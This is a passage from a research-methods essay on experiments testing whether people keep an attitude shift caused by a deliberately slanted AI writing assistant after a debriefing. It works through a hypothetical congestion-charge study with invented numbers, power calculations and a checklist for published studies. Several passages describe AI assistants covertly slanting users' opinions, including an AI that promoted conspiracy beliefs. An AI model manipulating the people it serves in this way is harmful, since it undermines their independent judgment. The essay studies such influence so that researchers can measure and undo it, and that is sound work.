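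Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. Akbulut and colleagues offered this to everyone, including people who had dropped out, and deleted one person's data on request. Deleting data doesn't reverse a change in attitude, and it can distort the result because the people who most resent the influence are the most likely to withdraw. Suppose that after a debriefing the 400 people in the exposure arm average 56 and the comparison arm averages 54, so the remaining shift is 2 points. If 20 people in the exposure arm whose scores had fallen to 40 then delete their answers, the average of the rest is 56.8 and the remaining shift appears to be 2.8 points. The researchers have to honour those requests, but they can report how many came from each arm and how much the missing answers could have changed the estimate.

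## A complete design with worked numbers

In this hypothetical study, with made-up results, researchers want to find out whether people like Joan would keep their new view of the congestion charge. Before collecting data, they write down their standard of endorsement, which is what people think of the charge after learning how the assistant was set up and considering the reasons on both sides.

### Two randomizations and four ratings

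In the first survey, participants rate the charge from 0 to 100 among questions on other subjects. Two weeks later, those who return write a short post about the charge. The software randomly gives half of them an assistant slanted in favour of the charge and the other half a balanced one, whose suggestions raters have already checked. Everyone then rates the charge again.

The software then randomizes participants a second time, regardless of which assistant they had. Half read a factual debriefing and write down the best reasons for and against the charge. The other half spend the same time writing about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the charge a third time, and a fourth time a month later. After the fourth rating, the second group also gets the debriefing and the reflection prompt, so that everyone receives an explanation before leaving the study.

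| Group | Two weeks before | After writing | After the second step | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant, debriefed at once | 50 | 60 | 56 | 54 |
| Balanced assistant, debriefed at once | 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Slanted assistant, debriefed at the end | 50 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Balanced assistant, debriefed at the end | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Statisticians call this a factorial design. Medical researchers often use one to test two treatments in a single trial, which is simplest if neither treatment changes the effect of the other. The historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts an old dispute about using the design when treatments do interact in this way. Neyman thought that factorial experiments work "very well if the interactions are non-existent". Yates replied that "it is only possible to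 assess interactions by experiments of the factorial type". The congestion-charge study uses the design for Yates's reason, since the researchers want to measure how much a debriefing changes the effect of the slant.

Participants with the balanced assistant also get the debriefing, because it can affect people who were never exposed to the influence it describes. Greene and Murphy's debriefing, for example, also lowered belief in invented stories that participants had not seen before.

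### Calculating the surviving shift and the withdrawn share

The surviving shift is the gap between the slanted and balanced groups after both have been debriefed and have reflected:

surviving shift = 56 − 52 = 4 points

The researchers compare it with the gap at the same moment between the two groups that are still waiting for their debriefing:

shift without debriefing = 59 − 50 = 9 points

The withdrawn share is the fraction of the second gap that is missing from the first:

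withdrawn share = 1 − (surviving shift / shift without debriefing) = 1 − 4/9 ≈ 56 percent

Support in the balanced group rose by 2 points after debriefing and reflection. If the slant had made no difference to how people responded, the debriefed people with the slanted assistant should also have risen by 2 points, from 59 to 61. They ended at 56, which is 5 points lower. Looking at this slanted group alone would give a different answer, because its average rose by 10 points and then fell by 4, which suggests that people gave up 40 percent of the increase.

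Dividing the remaining 4 points by the original 10 is also slightly wrong. It implies that 60 percent of the shift was withdrawn, but one of those 10 points faded within minutes in the group that was not debriefed.

Even the 56 percent figure may be too high, because 2 of the 5 withdrawn points come from the rise in the balanced group. That group may have risen only because its members thought of reasons that the slanted assistant had already given to everyone else. If so, nobody rejected those 2 points, and the slanted groups differ by only 3 points out of 9, or 33 percent. The researchers should report both figures.

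A published paper will often give the same results as a regression:

average rating = 50 + 9 × slanted + 2 × debriefed − 5 × slanted × debriefed

Here "slanted" is 1 for people who had the slanted assistant and 0 for the rest, and "debriefed" is coded the same way. With this coding, as the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, each separate term gives the effect for people who score 0 on the other variable. The 2 is therefore the effect of debriefing only for people with the balanced assistant. It is easy to misread it as the overall effect and conclude that debriefing makes people like the charge more. The −5 is the interaction, which is the number to look for.

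### The nearest published experiment

Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) used three of these four groups in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, which studied misinformation rather than AI. They repeated two well-known experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on elections, with 1,827 Americans. One group saw misinformation and answered questions before a standard debriefing, a second saw it and answered after the debriefing, and a third saw harmless content and got no debriefing.

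Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points among people who had not yet been debriefed and by 8.4 points among people who had. The difference of 5.9 points suggests a withdrawn share of about 41 percent. But the difference has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 13 points, so the debriefing may have done nothing or may have removed nearly all of the effect.

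The missing group would have seen the harmless content and then the debriefing. Suppose reading about vaccine misinformation lowers hesitancy by 3 points even in people who never saw any. The surviving effect would then be 11.4 points instead of 8.4, and the withdrawn share would be 20 percent instead of 41.

Clayton and colleagues also developed a stronger debriefing, in which people read a detailed fact-check and then had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. It improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than 2 points on a 7-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The stronger version would be a poor test of endorsement, because it tells people what to conclude and has them affirm it, but it is a good model for the explanation at the end of a study that has told people something false.

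### How many participants the study needs

The 5-point interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the sampling error of four averages. If each group has n people and answers have a residual standard deviation of 15 points, meaning the spread that is left after adjusting for earlier answers, the standard error is 2 × 15/√n. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the true interaction has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

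n = (2.8 × 2 × 15 / 5)² = 16.8² ≈ 283

people in each group, or about 1,130 in all. If a quarter of the people who take the first survey drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 1,510. Most of this loss should do little harm to the comparison, provided the software assigns people to an assistant only when they return for the second session. People who leave before then don't belong to any arm.

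The residual standard deviation of 15 assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8 with earlier ones. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) gives a method for this kind of calculation. In the simplest case, adjusting for earlier answers multiplies the required number of people by 1 − r², which is 0.36 here. A correlation of 0.8 over two weeks may be optimistic. With 0.6, the residual standard deviation is 20 and the study needs about 2,010 people.

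Everyone also rated the charge just before the debriefing, and that rating probably predicts the next one better than a rating from two weeks before. The researchers can adjust for it when they compare debriefed and waiting people who had the same assistant, but they must not do so when they compare the slanted and balanced groups, because it already contains the shift they want to measure.

*Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gain in precision from a baseline survey assumes the survey doesn't drive participants away. If it drives away a quarter of them, it is worth including only when 1 − r² is below 0.75, which means a correlation above 0.5 between baseline and final attitudes. Political attitudes are usually correlated more strongly than that, but attitudes on a brand-new topic might not be.

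Testing the original 10-point shift would take only about 71 people in total. The interaction is half as large, and its standard error is twice as big for the same number of people, so testing it takes 16 times as many, the ratio in the blog post's title. By the post's calculation, a study with 71 people would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that reached significance would exaggerate it more than threefold. In the congestion-charge study, those estimates would average about 17 points, so a team that got a significant result would report that debriefing had removed far more than the AI had added.

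Small studies of interactions are common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* surveyed 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18 percent for interactions of a typical size.

Some researchers avoid the problem by testing the shift separately with and without the debriefing. If the shift is significant only without it, they conclude that the debriefing worked. The methods blog Data Colada describes this as a very common error. Suppose each group had 50 people instead of 283 and the averages stayed the same. The 9-point shift without the debriefing would be significant (p = 0.003), and the 4-point shift with it would not (p = 0.18). But the difference between the two shifts would have a p-value of 0.24, which is little evidence that the debriefing worked.

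Even with 1,130 people, the 95 percent interval for the interaction runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the interval for the withdrawn share runs from about 20 to 83 percent. The study can show that the debriefing and reflection removed some of the shift, but not whether they removed a quarter of it or most of it. If the slant moved people by 6 points instead of 9 before the debriefing, and they withdrew the same share, the team would need about 2,540 people.

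### Using each person twice

The team could recruit fewer participants by having each person write two posts on different topics, one with each assistant, in random order. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on the wording of a question about welfare spending, in which using both of each person's answers cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Matching that precision without the second answers would have required more than four times as many people.

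The risk is that the first assistant's effects carry over into the second round. Joan may notice something odd about the slanted assistant and read the next one's suggestions more warily. Liu and Zhang prove that averaging the two rounds gives the right answer only if the average carryover is the same in both orders. If the true shift is 10 points and unequal carryover reduces the difference in the second round to 6, the two rounds average 8, and recruiting more people doesn't correct the error.

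Researchers often test for carryover and pool the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that under mild conditions this test has less power than the test of the treatment effect, and that using it to decide whether to pool typically gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. They recommend arguing in advance that carryover should be equal, and then reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the congestion-charge study, both posts would have to come before the debriefing, because a debriefing can't be undone. The team could use each person twice for the exposure but would still have to randomize the second step between people.

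### Separating the debriefing from the reflection

Because the debriefed groups also reflected, we can't tell whether the debriefing or the reflection removed the 5 points. A third randomization could separate the two effects by giving half of each group the reflection prompt and the other half an unrelated task. This would make eight groups, which yield four shifts.

| Shift between slanted and balanced | No reflection | Reflection |
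|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 9 | 8 |
| Debriefing | 7 | 4 |

Debriefing removes 3 points on average (2 without reflection, 4 with it), and reflection removes 2 (1 without debriefing, 3 with it). Each step removes 2 more points when combined with the other than it does alone.

Each of these pieces is smaller than the original 5 points, so estimating it takes more people. Under the same assumptions as before, the 3-point effect needs about 3,140 people in total and the 2-point effect about 7,060. Showing that the steps strengthen each other would take about 28,200, because the estimate combines eight averages instead of four. Few budgets would cover that many people, so the third factor makes sense only for a team that expects one step to produce most of the effect.

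Varying one step takes fewer resources than adding another. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) compared types of debriefing in an experiment with only 144 students, but a sample that size is enough to detect only large differences. If the main study finds a clear interaction, the team could run a second study without the reflection prompt and see how much of the interaction remains.

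### Four patterns of result

In the worked example, participants withdrew some of the shift and kept some. The table shows four purer patterns. Each entry gives the difference between the slanted and balanced groups, and the number before the slash is for people debriefed immediately.

| Pattern | After the second step (debriefed / waiting) | A month later (debriefed / waiting) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn at once | 1 / 9 | 1 / 6 |
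| Kept and lasting | 8 / 9 | 7 / 7 |
| Kept but fading | 8 / 9 | 2 / 2 |
| Overshooting | −3 / 9 | −2 / 6 |

If people withdraw the shift at once, that suggests they had not endorsed it, but they may also have resented the operator or tried to please the researchers. The month's delay helps a little to rule out both, since annoyance fades and people are less likely to remember what the researchers seemed to want. If the gap is still 1 point after a reminder of the debriefing, those explanations become less likely. If it has grown back to 5 points without a reminder, people may have stopped thinking about the slant.

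A shift that people keep after the debriefing, and that lasts, is the best evidence of endorsement this design can produce. But the same pattern would appear if nobody had read the debriefing. Asking participants what the assistant was set up to do can rule that out. It cannot rule out that they understood the debriefing and invented reasons for a view they already held, though adding a group whose assistant argues against the charge would help with that.

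A shift that people keep at first but lose within a month can have different causes. If both gaps shrink from 8 or 9 points to 2, the debriefing can't be responsible, because half of the people hadn't had it. People probably forgot the assistant's reasons or heard better ones. If only the debriefed people lose the shift, so that the gaps after a month are 2 and 7, that would suggest that they kept their view on the day but reconsidered it later. A study that debriefed everybody at once couldn't distinguish these explanations.

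In the overshooting pattern, people who had the slanted assistant end up less favourable to the charge than people who had the balanced one, and the withdrawn share is above 100 percent (here 1 + 3/9, or 133 percent). They may have overestimated how far the assistant moved them and corrected too much, or they may be punishing the operator. Neither is a considered judgment about the charge, so the researchers should not describe the overshoot as an especially firm rejection.

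A participant who ends below their starting point has not necessarily overshot in this sense. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the promoting conversation, and then to 10 after the correction. But the corrective conversation alone might have taken the same person from 49 to 10.

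If a quarter of the 1,130 people don't return after a month, and the answers of those who do correlate at 0.6 with their baseline answers, the interval for each one-month gap would extend about 3.8 points either way. The study could then usually distinguish a gap of 7 points from a gap of 2. The interval for the difference between the two one-month gaps would extend about 5.4 points either way, so the researchers could easily miss people who changed their minds at home.

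### Did everyone keep some of it, or some people all of it?

A surviving shift of 4 points is an average, and different individual responses could produce it. Suppose the slant had moved every participant by 9 points. After the debriefing, each of them might have kept 4 points, or four in nine might have kept all 9 while the rest kept none (4/9 × 9 = 4). In the first case, everyone took the debriefing as a reason to trust the assistant's arguments somewhat less. In the second, it had no effect on nearly half of them.

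The spread of the answers helps almost not at all. In the all-or-nothing case, the residual standard deviation rises from 15 to about 15.7, and detecting that reliably would take more than 4,000 people per group. Real shifts also vary from person to person before any debriefing, which would make the spread even harder to interpret. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to predict how far the AI could move different people, and estimated a distance between promotion and debunking of 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter.

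With a yes-or-no choice, each person either switches or doesn't. The 5-point drop in kept books that Salvi and colleagues found, for example, came from a few people switching while everyone else's choice stayed the same. Researchers who want to know how many people change course after a debriefing can therefore add a choice of this kind, such as whether to sign a petition for the charge. They would still not know which of those people the AI had influenced.

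Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem, as Zhang and Richardson (2025) explain in *Individual Treatment Effect*, but an experiment can rule out some possibilities. In *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) developed tests that put a lower limit on the number of people whose treatment effect was larger than a chosen amount. In the congestion-charge study, such a test might show that at least a fifth of the debriefed people still favoured the charge more than they would have with a balanced assistant.

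The answer can depend heavily on which test the researchers choose, so they should name the test before seeing the data. When Kim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on teacher training, their combined test suggested that about half of the trained teachers had benefited, whereas an unlucky choice of a single test would have suggested that only a small minority had.

### A checklist for published studies

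These questions apply to any paper that claims to show whether people stand by an attitude that an AI gave them.

1. Did the researchers randomize who got the debriefing before the final rating? Without a group that is still waiting, fading and repeated questions look like withdrawal.
2. Did the comparison arm get the same debriefing before its final rating? If it didn't, look for any content that would move people who had never used the AI.
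3. Did people answer again about the very thing the AI had influenced? Satisfaction with the AI, or willingness to keep a product, is a different question.
4. What did the debriefing say, word for word? The wording is often in an appendix. Look for arguments against the AI's position.
5. What counts as success? Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, measured the opinions of 251 people four times and judged each remedy by how close it brought them to their starting point. That alone doesn't show that people rejected the misinformation.
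6. Does the paper give an interval for the difference between the two shifts? One significant shift and one that isn't significant don't add up to a withdrawn share.
7. Are the averages for all the groups there? A gap can close from either side.
8. Did anyone ask again after some weeks, and did they remind people of the debriefing before asking?
9. How many people left each group, and at which step?
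10. Did the researchers state their standard of endorsement and their main test before they saw the data?
11. Does the conclusion say "people kept half of the shift" when the data show only that half of the average shift remained?

The table applies five of these questions to the three experiments that come closest to the design.

| Question | Clayton and colleagues, vaccine misinformation | Costello and colleagues, first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories | Salvi and colleagues, sponsored books |
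|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefing randomized? | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison arm debriefed before its final answer? | No | No | Yes |
| Final answer about what had been influenced? | Yes | Yes | No, a choice between the book and a dollar |
| Debriefing without counterarguments? | A standard debriefing | No, a second AI rebutted the first | Yes |
| Asked again weeks later? | No | No | No |
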